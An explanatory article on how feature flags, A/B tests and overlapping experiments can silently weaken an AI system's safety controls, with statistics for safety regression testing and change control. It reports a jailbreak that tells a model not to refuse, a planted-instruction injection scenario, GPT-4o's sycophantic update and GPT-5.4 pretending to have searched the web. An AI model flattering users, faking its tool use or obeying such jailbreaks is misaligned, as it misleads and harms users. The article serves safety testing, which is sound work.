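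The software should have deleted older reasoning only once, but after the first long pause it kept only the latest block of reasoning on every turn until the session ended. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, Claude lost its reasoning from the current task as well. As Claude worked, it had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The change was intended to cut costs, but it probably raised them, because the constant deletions meant that later requests no longer matched the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some people used up their allowance faster than expected.

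The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which few tests would include. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One was an internal trial of how the server queued messages. The other changed how the product displayed Claude's reasoning, and it suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when testing the version customers had. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

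This interaction works in the opposite direction, with the second change hiding the damage done by the first. It's arguably harder to deal with than the one in the medical example. A team that tests the two changes together finds no fault. The fault appears when somebody ends the experiment that was hiding it, and that person will naturally suspect that ending the experiment caused it.

Some users doubted parts of Anthropic's account. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company had deleted the reasoning to save money and was using speed as an excuse. Sending less text saves both money and time, so the two motives are hard to separate. Another user claimed that the instructions to be brief stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, and wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ takes the resulting improvement as support for Anthropic's view that the word limits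 had hurt quality, but this is weak evidence because the script also countered other instructions, such as one against re-reading. In a more substantial independent audit, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited to editing straight away, which fits the faults Anthropic described.

### From lost quality to lost safety

The same kinds of change could weaken a safety control, though the Claude Code case doesn't show that they did. Changes to reasoning effort have the most direct link to safety, because the tests on DeepSeek's R1 models showed that the amount of reasoning can affect how often a model refuses.

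Deleting an agent's earlier reasoning could make it more vulnerable to untrusted material. Suppose an agent opens a web page, notices hidden instructions from a stranger, and decides in its reasoning to ignore them. If that reasoning is later deleted while the page stays in its history, the agent has to recognise the trick again and may fail to do so.

A 3% drop would also be more serious on a safety test. If a model's refusal rate for harmful requests falls from 99% to 96%, it answers four times as many of them. Users' complaints helped Anthropic find the Claude Code faults, but few users would complain that a model failed to refuse.

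Safety systems are also particularly vulnerable to interactions between changes because their controls back each other up. Imagine a filter that misses 5% of harmful requests and a model that answers 2% of those it receives. If the two fail independently, one harmful request in 1,000 gets a harmful answer. A faster filter that misses 50% would raise this to 10 in 1,000, and so would a livelier prompt that, on its own, makes the model answer 20%. Each team may reasonably decide that its change is acceptable because the other control is in place. With both changes live, the figure is 100 in 1,000, because each team relied on a protection that the other weakened.

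## Why can an A/B test look good while safety gets worse?

Product teams often decide whether to keep a change by running an A/B test for a week or two and comparing averages, such as the share of users who return the next day. Because users are assigned at random, the groups differ only by the change and by chance, and both experience the same news and school holidays.

A language model's behaviour can vary a lot from week to week. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was live than they changed when the next model replaced it. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. Comparing last month with this month would mix the effect of a change with these other causes, but an A/B test separates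 them.

An A/B test measures only what the team chose to measure. It can miss a drop in safety when no metric covers the harm, when the harm is rare, when users like the harmful behaviour, or when the change breaks the detector that the metric relies on.

### Harm that no metric covers

Large companies have formal rules for reading A/B tests. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule at Spotify. In its example, a team wants people to play more music, so the success metric is minutes of music played. Minutes of podcasts played is a guardrail metric, because the team doesn't want music to grow at the expense of podcasts. The team also watches for a rise in crashes and checks that the two groups are the intended sizes.

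InfoQ (2021) reports that Airbnb built a similar system because a change that improves one team's metrics can hurt another team's. Such a system checks only the metrics that teams have added to it, so it won't detect harmful answers unless one of those metrics measures them.

A laboratory study by Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, shows how much the usual metrics can miss. Some language models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. An operator can speed up such a model by changing one line of configuration to use fewer experts per token. When the researchers used about two thirds of the usual number, the models wrote 15% to 28% faster with eight requests running at once. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points.

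The researchers also sent harmful requests inside a jailbreak that told the model not to refuse. Qwen1.5-MoE went from complying with 46.6% of them to 65.0%. Compliance also rose significantly in two other models, while two more became safer.

An A/B test of this setting might well have looked excellent. Without the jailbreak, Qwen1.5-MoE answered no more harmful requests than before, so the problem would have shown up only among the few users who try jailbreaks. The model also refused fewer harmless requests (18.8% instead of 24.0% on one test set), which a product team would have counted as another benefit.

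### Harm that is too rare to show up

A test can include the right metric and still be too small. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of an assistant's conversations contains a harmful answer and a change doubles that rate. The number of conversations needed in each group is roughly:

n = (z_a + z_b)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

Here p1 and p2 are the rates of harm in the old and new versions. The value of z_a depends on how often the team will tolerate a false alarm, and is 1.96 for the usual 5% (two-sided). The value of z_b depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002, the formula gives:

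n = 7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.00000001 ≈ 235,000

The test needs about 235,000 conversations in each group. With that many, the old version would give about 24 harmful answers on average, and the new one about 47.

A team needs far less data to detect a change in a product metric. Detecting a rise from 40% to 42% in the share of users who return the next day takes about 9,500 users in each group. If each user has one conversation, the team can expect about one harmful answer from the old version and two from the new. In about four out of ten such tests, the new version will give no more harmful answers than the old one, even though its underlying rate is twice as high.

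The figure of 235,000 also requires every conversation to be graded correctly. Suppose an automated grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. In the old version, it would raise about eleven false alarms for every harmful answer it caught, and the test would need about 2.2 million conversations in each group. The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent. If a few determined people send most of the harmful requests, the result may depend on which group those people are assigned to.

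Some misbehaviour is common enough for an A/B test to catch. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. It did so in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations, and a test could detect a doubling of that rate with about 67,000 conversations in each group. But they point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%, and it is no higher in an A/B test of the same size.

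Researchers can make rare harm easier to study in a laboratory. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that testing only one or a few answers per question may create a false sense of security. It proposes importance sampling, in which researchers steer the model to give harmful answers more often and then correct for the steering. An answer made 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of an answer. Nobody could responsibly steer a live product towards harm, so an A/B test can only record harmful answers at their natural rate.

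### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Suppose a small test finds 2 harmful answers in 20,000 conversations with the old version and 5 in 20,000 with the new one. The difference isn't statistically significant, so the team may report that the change had no effect on safety. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 fewer to about 4 more harmful answers per 10,000 conversations. The old rate was about 1 per 10,000, so these results are compatible with a fivefold increase in harmful answers.

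A non-inferiority test avoids this mistake by making the team show that the change is safe enough. Before the test starts, the team chooses a margin, m, which is the largest loss it would accept. The test begins from the assumption that the loss is at least that large:

- Null hypothesis: p2 − p1 ≥ m
- Alternative: p2 − p1 < m

The change passes only if the data rule out a loss of m or more. With too few conversations, the data usually can't rule out such a loss, so the change fails, whereas an ordinary test would usually find "no significant difference".

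The margin largely determines the size of the test. Suppose the old rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000 conversations, the change has no effect, and the team accepts a 5% risk of passing a change that raises the rate by the full margin. With a margin of 1 extra harmful answer per 10,000 conversations, the test needs about 124,000 conversations in each group for 80% power. With a margin of 1 extra per 50,000, it needs about 3.1 million.

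Spotify uses non-inferiority tests for its guardrail metrics. For metrics it calls deterioration metrics, such as crashes in the example above, it tests only for a significant change for the worse. That is reasonable for crashes, which presumably happen often enough for the test to detect an increase. If a team treated harmful answers as a deterioration metric, the metric would nearly always pass, because the test would be too small to detect an increase.

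Each additional guardrail metric also makes a harmless change more likely to fail, because a change has to pass all of them. With five independent metrics at 80% power each, a change with no effect would pass all five only about a third of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by giving each test more power, which requires more users, as Spotify also explains in its guide to guardrail metrics. A team in a hurry therefore has a practical reason to leave the safety metric out.

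Potraghloo and colleagues ran a non-inferiority test on the safety of a fix they developed. The fix uses all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to fewer. They accepted a rise of up to 3 percentage points in the share of harmful requests answered, and tested the fix on 889 new requests with the same jailbreak. The fix passed on Qwen1.5-MoE, where the share rose by 0.6 points, and on another model, OLMoE, where the share rose by 0.8. It failed on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the share rose by 2.6 points, because the data couldn't rule out a true rise of 3 or more.

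A statistician can't choose the margin for the company, because it is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. A margin of three points may be tolerable for a model that already answers nearly half of all jailbroken requests, but not for one that refuses almost all of them.

### Harm that users like

Collecting more data doesn't help if the test's metric improves when answers become more harmful. A/B tests often measure which answers users choose, how they rate them and whether they return. People tend to give high ratings to sycophantic answers, which flatter them or wrongly agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated such answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more, even though the answers could impair their judgement.

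People still tend to prefer sycophantic AI after trying alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. They picked the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

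In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini's ordinary behaviour with its behaviour under three system prompts, one that put accuracy first and two that made it sycophantic to different degrees. In an automated test that repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer, it stayed accurate 81.9% of the time with the accuracy prompt, 59.6% without any of these prompts, and 8.7% with the more sycophantic of the other two.

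About 400 people then used these versions to discuss politics or improve an email. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary model, so extra flattery doesn't always raise ratings. But a modest difference could have gone undetected, because each study had about 50 people per version.

If a company had A/B tested these prompts, it would probably have rejected the one that produced accurate answers and had no obvious reason to reject the one with which the model nearly always gave in.

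### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a sycophantic model after a favourable A/B test. The company had retrained GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, so this was not a case of someone changing a flag or a threshold. It is evidence about the limits of experiments, and those limits apply to configuration changes too. (The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes the company as turning a dial, but that is a figure of speech.)

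According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A reward signal is a score that steers training towards some answers and away from others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

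The combined model did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, including most of those on behaviour. OpenAI then ran a small A/B test. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. The company weighed the good results against the testers' unease and launched the update.

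The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

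The New York Times investigation describes more commercial pressure than OpenAI does. According to another reprint, Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, adds that return rates had become key measures of success.

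The two accounts also differ on whether testers specifically warned about sycophancy. In The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If The Decoder is right, OpenAI overrode a specific warning and not just a vague feeling. The investigation also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. But worrying conversations had reached OpenAI's leaders by March, so the April update can't fully explain these crises.

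A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the model. A longer one might have helped, if users had grown tired of the flattery. OpenAI now calls the launch "the wrong call" and has promised several reforms:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the A/B results look good.
- Tests before deployment will include sycophancy.
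- Hands-on testing will carry more weight, and volunteers may try some updates early.
- OpenAI will improve its automated evaluations and A/B tests, and will announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the human testers. That seems right in this case, but expert testers will sometimes feel uneasy about a model that is fine. When testers feel uneasy, it is probably sensible to delay the launch until someone has identified and measured what is bothering them.

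### When the detector stops working

Some companies may use their own filter as the safety metric and count how many answers it flags in each group. This fails if the change affects the filter. Suppose the filter flags 0.5% of conversations in the old version. In the new version, 30% of its checks time out and the system lets those answers through, so the flagged share falls to 0.35%. With 50,000 conversations in each group, that is 175 flags instead of 250. The drop is highly statistically significant, and the team's dashboard shows it as a safety improvement.

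Testing on more users would only make this false result more convincing, and the change would easily pass a non-inferiority test. Raising a threshold gives a similarly misleading result, because nobody counts the harmful requests it misses. A flag like Anthropic's, which removed the logging along with the blocking, would reduce the number of recorded harmful requests to zero.

The team can protect itself by having people, or a separate model that the change can't affect, grade a random sample from each group. It can also check that the filter scored the same share of conversations in both groups. Spotify's check on the sizes of its groups similarly tests whether the experiment is valid before anyone reads the results.

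This example is invented. The GPT-4o update involved retraining, and the study of experts was done in a laboratory, so neither was a live A/B test that loosened a safety filter's threshold. Any claim about how such a test would turn out in practice is an inference from the statistics.

### Hundreds of experiments at once

Large companies also run many experiments on the same users. *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Agarwal, O'Brien and Meyer, 2010) reports that Google tests almost every change that could affect what its users experience, and describes the system that lets these experiments overlap. Microsoft's search engine ran more than 250 experiments on a typical day in 2013, and almost every user was in about 15 of them (Bing, 2013).

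One common design divides a product's settings into layers. A user can be in only one experiment per layer but can be in experiments in several layers at once. The software assigns users at random separately for each layer, so being in the new version of one experiment doesn't make a user more likely to be in the new version of an experiment in another layer. Engineers put settings that might clash into the same layer.

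In Microsoft's *A/B Interactions*, published in August 2023, Monwhea Jeng describes how red advertising text and a red background may each be fine alone but together make the text invisible. He argues that such clashes are rare. His team looked at four major products, each with hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. For every pair of tests running on a single day, and for every metric, they checked whether the effect of one test depended on which version of the other a user had.

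Three products showed no sign of interactions between tests. In the fourth, the team found interactions in 1 of every 50,000 combinations of test pair and metric. In those cases, no change had a significant benefit in one group and a significant harm in another.

This is good evidence that teams can usually run ordinary product tests together, but much weaker evidence about rare safety outcomes. Microsoft acknowledges that the analysis might miss a small interaction, such as an effect of 10% in one group and 11% in another. That seldom matters when deciding whether to release a feature, since the team would release it either way. But when a harm is rare, even an interaction that doubles its rate is hard to detect.

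Suppose two tests each split users in half, and the harm rate is 1 in 10,000 in every group except the one with both changes, where it is 2 in 10,000. To detect this interaction with the usual 80% power, the company needs about 392,000 conversations in each of the four groups, or nearly 1.6 million in all. That is more than three times as many as it needs to detect a single change that doubles the rate. If the company checks thousands of pairs, it also has to require stronger evidence for each one to avoid many false alarms.

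Harmful interactions are probably still uncommon, because most pairs of tests change unrelated parts of a product. But engineers have to guess which tests might clash, and safety controls can depend on settings in unexpected ways. In the earlier example of a safety rule moved into a conversation's first message, one team was editing prompts and another was saving memory. An engineer could easily have put those experiments in different layers.

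When Microsoft suspects that two tests will interact, it can separate them so that no user is in both. An AI company could do the same for tests that affect the same safety control, but each test would then have fewer users, which would make rare harm even harder to detect.

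## How should a safety regression test be built?

A safety regression test is a fixed test that a team repeats after every change to compare the system's safety behaviour with an accepted baseline. The test includes its own harmful prompts, so the team does not have to wait for users to send them, as it would in an A/B test, where few arrive. In the earlier example of a service that receives 100 harmful requests a day, a test with 3,000 harmful prompts contains as many as the service would receive in a month, and no user sees the answers.

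### From prompts to a verdict

The team starts by choosing a fixed set of prompts. The set needs harmful requests that the system should refuse and harmless requests that it should answer, since otherwise a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. It also needs borderline requests, such as the question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, because a small change tends to show up there first. Larsen found that models were less consistent on the prompts they complied with more often. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends adding cases that the system has failed before.

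Prompt sets become less useful over time because they saturate or leak. A set is saturated when the system refuses every harmful prompt so firmly that a moderate loss of safety wouldn't change any result. A set leaks when its prompts end up in the training data of the model or the filter, which may then handle those prompts well and similar ones badly. Keeping the set private slows leaks, but only new prompts fix saturation. *RADE* recommends running a persistent set alongside a fresh one. If scores hold steady on the old prompts and fall on new ones of similar difficulty, the team should suspect a leak.

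The team then sends each prompt along the same path as a user's request, through the router, system prompt, filters and time limits. If xAI's account is right, testing the model alone would have found nothing new in Grok in July 2025, because the model hadn't changed.

The test should record both the final answer and what each control did. Suppose a filter normally stops 95% of harmful requests and the model answers 2% of those that reach it. If the filter breaks, a test with 100 harmful prompts will produce two harmful answers on average, and about 13% of the time it will produce none. But the number of prompts the filter blocks will fall from about 95 to zero.

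The test also has to run with the live settings of every user group, including staff, contractors and API customers. The list of groups should come from the flag service, because an outdated manual list may omit some. A new group has no baseline, and the test should report this as a failure instead of skipping the group. *RTP-LLM* (2026), a paper on Alibaba's software for running language models, describes a similar precaution in which regression records account for missing baselines and invalid measurements.

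A test that only looks for changes would have missed Anthropic's contractor gap, so each group also needs a fixed minimum, such as a share of weapons questions that the filter must block. A group should be exempt only if someone has formally approved the exemption.

Testing one answer per prompt can mislead because the model samples its words. Larsen compared smaller samples from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict of five answers. A single answer matched that verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but 90.3% at temperature 1, where three answers matched it 94.8% of the time. A majority verdict is too lenient for safety testing because a prompt that gets two harmful answers out of five would count as refused, so it is better to count every failure.

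Testing at temperature 0 would give steadier results, but it would test a configuration that users may not have. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also advises against it because lowering the temperature can turn random variation between answers to the same question into larger differences between questions, which repeated sampling can't average out.

A grader, usually another language model, then labels the answers. Larsen had two models grade the same 35,005 answers, and they agreed on 89.1%. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 8.3% of the answers as full compliance, while Llama 3.1 70B labelled 5.6% that way. A team that switched from the Llama grader to the Claude one between the baseline and the new run would see measured compliance rise by about half with no change to the system. The team therefore has to keep the grader's model and instructions fixed. If it replaces the grader,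 it should regrade the stored baseline answers with the new one. People should also read a sample of the verdicts, including some passes, because a fixed grader can repeat the same mistakes in every run.

The final step is to decide whether to deploy the update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a "compatibility gate" with a separate requirement for each category of risk. In its example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of database tasks must pass, all structured output must have the right format, and there must be no security violations. If any category falls short, the gate blocks the update until someone reviews it.

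### What should trigger a run

Any change that could affect the system's answers, or the controls that act on them, should trigger a run of the test. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) lists the model, the prompts, the decoding parameters, external tools, and the components that validate and filter text. Feature flags, thresholds, timeouts and routing rules belong on the list too. The framework for regulated software lists only the model or its provider, prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents, and major updates to those documents. A company that followed it literally would not run the test when an engineer raised the temperature or relaxed a filter.

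*AI Assurance* (2026) recommends treating every prompt change as a code change that needs its own evaluation before release. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to that product's system prompt. If a team changes both the model and the prompt, *AI Assurance* recommends testing the new model with the old prompt first. This makes it easier to tell which change caused a failure.

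A change made for one model can affect others. *RTP-LLM* reports that when Alibaba's engineers alter a shared component, they have to retest the existing configurations that depend on it.

Companies that use another company's model also need to run the test on a schedule, because the provider can change the model without notice. Chishti and colleagues saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next. They suspect the provider silently changed the model, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so random variation is also a plausible explanation.

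### What a clean run proves

Suppose a team runs n independent harmful prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. For a service that receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, 300 clean runs are still consistent with up to 100 harmful answers daily.

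Running 300 prompts ten times each also makes 3,000 runs, but it doesn't lower the bound to 0.1%. If the model always fails on 1% of harmful requests and never on the rest, a random set of 300 prompts has about a 5% chance of containing none of the requests it fails on, and then no number of repeats will reveal a failure. Repeats do help with prompts on which the model fails only occasionally. If it fails on a prompt one time in ten, a single answer has a 10% chance of revealing this and ten answers have a 65% chance.

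Miller separates the two sources of error. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is:

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Raising K shrinks only the second term, while raising n shrinks both. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to easy, taking four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

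A team might write 50 harmful requests and disguise each in 20 ways. The resulting 1,000 prompts may not provide much more information than the original 50, because they are variations on the same requests. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping roughly tripled the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average.

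### Comparing the same prompts

The old and new versions should receive the same prompts, so that differences in prompt difficulty mostly cancel out. For example, a team could send the same 1,000 harmful prompts to both versions and collect one answer per prompt from each.

| | New version refuses | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 966 | 14 |
| Old version fails | 2 | 18 |

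Failures have risen from 20 to 32. Results changed on only 16 prompts, and 14 of those changes were for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. If the team instead treated the results as coming from two unrelated sets of prompts, it would calculate that a difference this large appears by chance about 9% of the time, and it might let the change through. Comparing results prompt by prompt also gives the engineers 14 prompts to investigate.

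Miller gives the general formula:

Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old)

The more the two versions fail on the same prompts, the larger the covariance between their results and the smaller the uncertainty about the difference between them. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra prompts.

A comparison of overall averages can hide a loss in one area. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that updates can raise average accuracy while breaking answers that used to be right. Across six benchmarks, no single signal, such as the model's confidence, reliably predicted which answers would break. A team therefore has no obvious way to avoid rerunning the prompts.

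Muse and colleagues recommend judging results by "slices", groups of similar prompts on which the system performs consistently. The test fails if any slice gets worse than its threshold. This matters because changing the model can break some kinds of tasks while leaving others intact. In a small manual trial by Chishti and colleagues, with 25 prompts and several Claude models, database and login code stayed stable between models, but tasks with structured output often broke.

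Most of this research is about programming and mathematics. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025), for example, found that fine-tuning code models on data from other programming languages raised syntax errors by up to 12%. Averages should also be able to hide declines in safety, but these studies don't measure how often an improvement in one category of harm hides a decline in another.

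### Setting a tolerance

A gate that blocked every change with a worse score than the baseline would fail an unchanged system nearly half the time because of random variation, and engineers would soon ignore it. The team can measure this variation by repeatedly testing the unchanged live system and comparing the results. If the number of failures ranges from 14 to 27 across these runs, 25 failures after a change is within the normal range, but 40 is cause for alarm.

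Checking many slices produces more false alarms. In an example from *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), comparing four models in pairs takes six tests. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each test, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26% if the tests are independent, and it was about 19% in a simulation. A safety test with five categories and six user groups requires 30 comparisons, which raises the chance to 79% if they are independent. Lowering the rate for each comparison to about 0.17% would bring that chance back to 5%, but the team would then need more prompts to detect the same loss.

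*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. A version fails if the evidence shows that its success rate has dropped by more than the tolerance. If there are too few runs to tell, the verdict is inconclusive and the team collects more. The team has to add the new runs to the old ones, because an engineer who reruns a failed test until it passes will eventually get a bad change through. A bad change with a 20% chance of passing each time has about a two-thirds chance of passing at least once in five tries.

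The team should compare each release with the last baseline that someone deliberately accepted, rather than letting the baseline move automatically. If every version may be half a percentage point worse than the last, ten releases can lose five points without failing a test. For the most dangerous categories, it may be better to set the tolerance to zero and have a person examine every harmful answer.

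### Ten flags in six configurations

Ten on/off flags allow 1,024 configurations, too many to test fully. A covering array is a much smaller set of configurations that includes every combination of values for any two settings, or any three, and so on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example in which five configurations cover every combination of values for any two of four on/off settings.

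Six configurations are enough for ten flags. The set below uses a construction that *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) implements in mathematical software.

| Configuration | Flags switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each flag is on in three of the last five configurations, and no two flags have the same three. Any two groups of three out of five must overlap, so every two flags are on together at least once. Because the groups differ, each flag is also on at least once while the other is off, and both are off in configuration 1. Six is the fewest configurations that can cover all these combinations. According to *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025), mathematicians know the exact minimum for pairs of on/off settings, for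 any number of settings. The minimum grows slowly as flags are added, and twenty flags need only eight configurations.

This method would have caught the invented fault in the medical assistant, which needed only two changes. But it can miss faults that need three settings, because three flags have eight possible combinations and six configurations can't include all eight. In the table, 30 of the 120 possible trios, such as flags A, F and I, are never all on together.

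Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, show that 13 configurations are enough to test every combination of values for any three of ten on/off flags. They also report that, in a NASA database, a single setting triggered 67% of failures, while combinations of up to two accounted for 93% and up to three for 98%. But testing every pair of values found only 53% of the faults that researchers had planted in 41 versions of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, while testing combinations of up to five found them all. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that testing all pairs is not enough, and reports that nearly all failures involve between one and six factors.

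Those figures come from ordinary software, where a combination of settings usually either fails or doesn't. In an AI system, a bad combination may only raise the rate of harmful answers, so each configuration needs enough prompts to detect the rise. A hundred harmful prompts would probably reveal a jump from 1% to 9%, but not a jump from 0.1% to 0.9%. Thresholds and temperatures also have many possible values, so the team has to pick a few of each to test.

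Testing quickly becomes expensive. Running a thousand prompts three times each in six configurations produces 18,000 answers, and repeating the test for different user groups adds more. Testing agents costs more. Bhardwaj estimates that testing 50 tasks 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if each run cost $5 to $15. His own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about 3 cents a run, so the estimate depends heavily on the task.

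Bhardwaj reports that stopping each test once the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%. This helps most when failures are common. Even with early stopping, a team needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A sensible compromise is to run a small set of tests after every change, and the full set before major releases and after any change that involves a safety control. Muse and colleagues offer a method for choosing which slices of the test set to run first. It found worsened slices sooner than a random order did, but they tested it only on systems that fix software bugs.

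### Testing the values that will go live

A covering array may not include the configuration the company is about to release, so the team should test that one first. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, developed a way to do this for five cloud software systems, none of them AI systems. Ordinary software tests often use default or hard-coded settings, so they can pass while the real settings are broken. Sun and colleagues converted existing tests into "ctests", which use the values a company is about to deploy. When someone changes a setting, only the ctests that depend on it need to run.

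The researchers reproduced 64 real failures caused by configuration changes. Ctests detected 62 of them, including 51 before any tests were rewritten by hand. In 13 of the 64 cases, the new value was valid but exposed a bug in the code. Tools that only check whether a value is valid can't find such bugs, but ctests found 11 of the 13.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work for safety. In 58 of the 62 detected failures, the program reported an error, but an AI system with a weakened filter usually keeps running normally. In a second experiment, which may be a better guide, the researchers introduced 1,055 wrong values, and ctests missed 300. In 184 of those cases, no test exercised the affected behaviour, and in another 42, a test exercised it but nothing checked the result. The remaining 74 had no visible effect.

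An AI company can still borrow the main idea. Its safety test should read the current flags, thresholds and decoding parameters from the production system each time it runs. If the test uses a saved copy of these settings, it will miss any changes made since the copy was saved.

### Harms that nobody thought to test

The gaps that Sun and colleagues found are harder to close for language models, because users can type anything and the answers can be harmful in many ways. OpenAI's evaluations, for instance, didn't measure sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their prompts by anticipating failures and had no principled way to tell how much behaviour the prompts covered.

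One partial remedy is to look for any change in behaviour, whether or not it matches a known harm. *RADE* proposes measuring the share of requests whose type of outcome changes between versions, such as from a refusal to an answer. If the outcome changes for 120 out of 10,000 ordinary requests, people can read those 120 and may find a problem that no one had listed. Some outcomes will differ by chance, so the team should also measure how many change when it runs the same version twice.

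The measure doesn't detect a change in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. A model that becomes more flattering still answers the same questions, so its score could be zero. To catch changes like that, the team needs hands-on testers, like the ones who had doubts about the GPT-4o update. The team can then turn their findings into new prompts for the next test.

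## What change control protects safety settings?

A safety regression test protects users only if somebody runs it before a change goes live and the release depends on the result. Change control is the set of rules that ensures both. These rules specify who may change a setting, what they must find out first, who can block the change, and how to restore the old value if something goes wrong.

Most methods for controlling changes to settings are older than chatbots. NIST publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies follow and private companies can adopt. Two of its controls, CM-3 and CM-4, cover changes to a system. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes much of the tooling, which Facebook built because thousands of its engineers were changing settings thousands of times a day. Neither NIST nor Facebook designed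 these methods to prevent harmful answers from a language model, so an AI company has to adapt them.

### One experiment, from request to record

Suppose users of a chat assistant complain about false refusals. An engineer on the growth team wants to raise the harm filter's threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 for 5% of users for two weeks. The company's homework app for schools and the software that suspends accounts also use this setting, `harm_threshold`, but the engineer believes it affects only the chat assistant.

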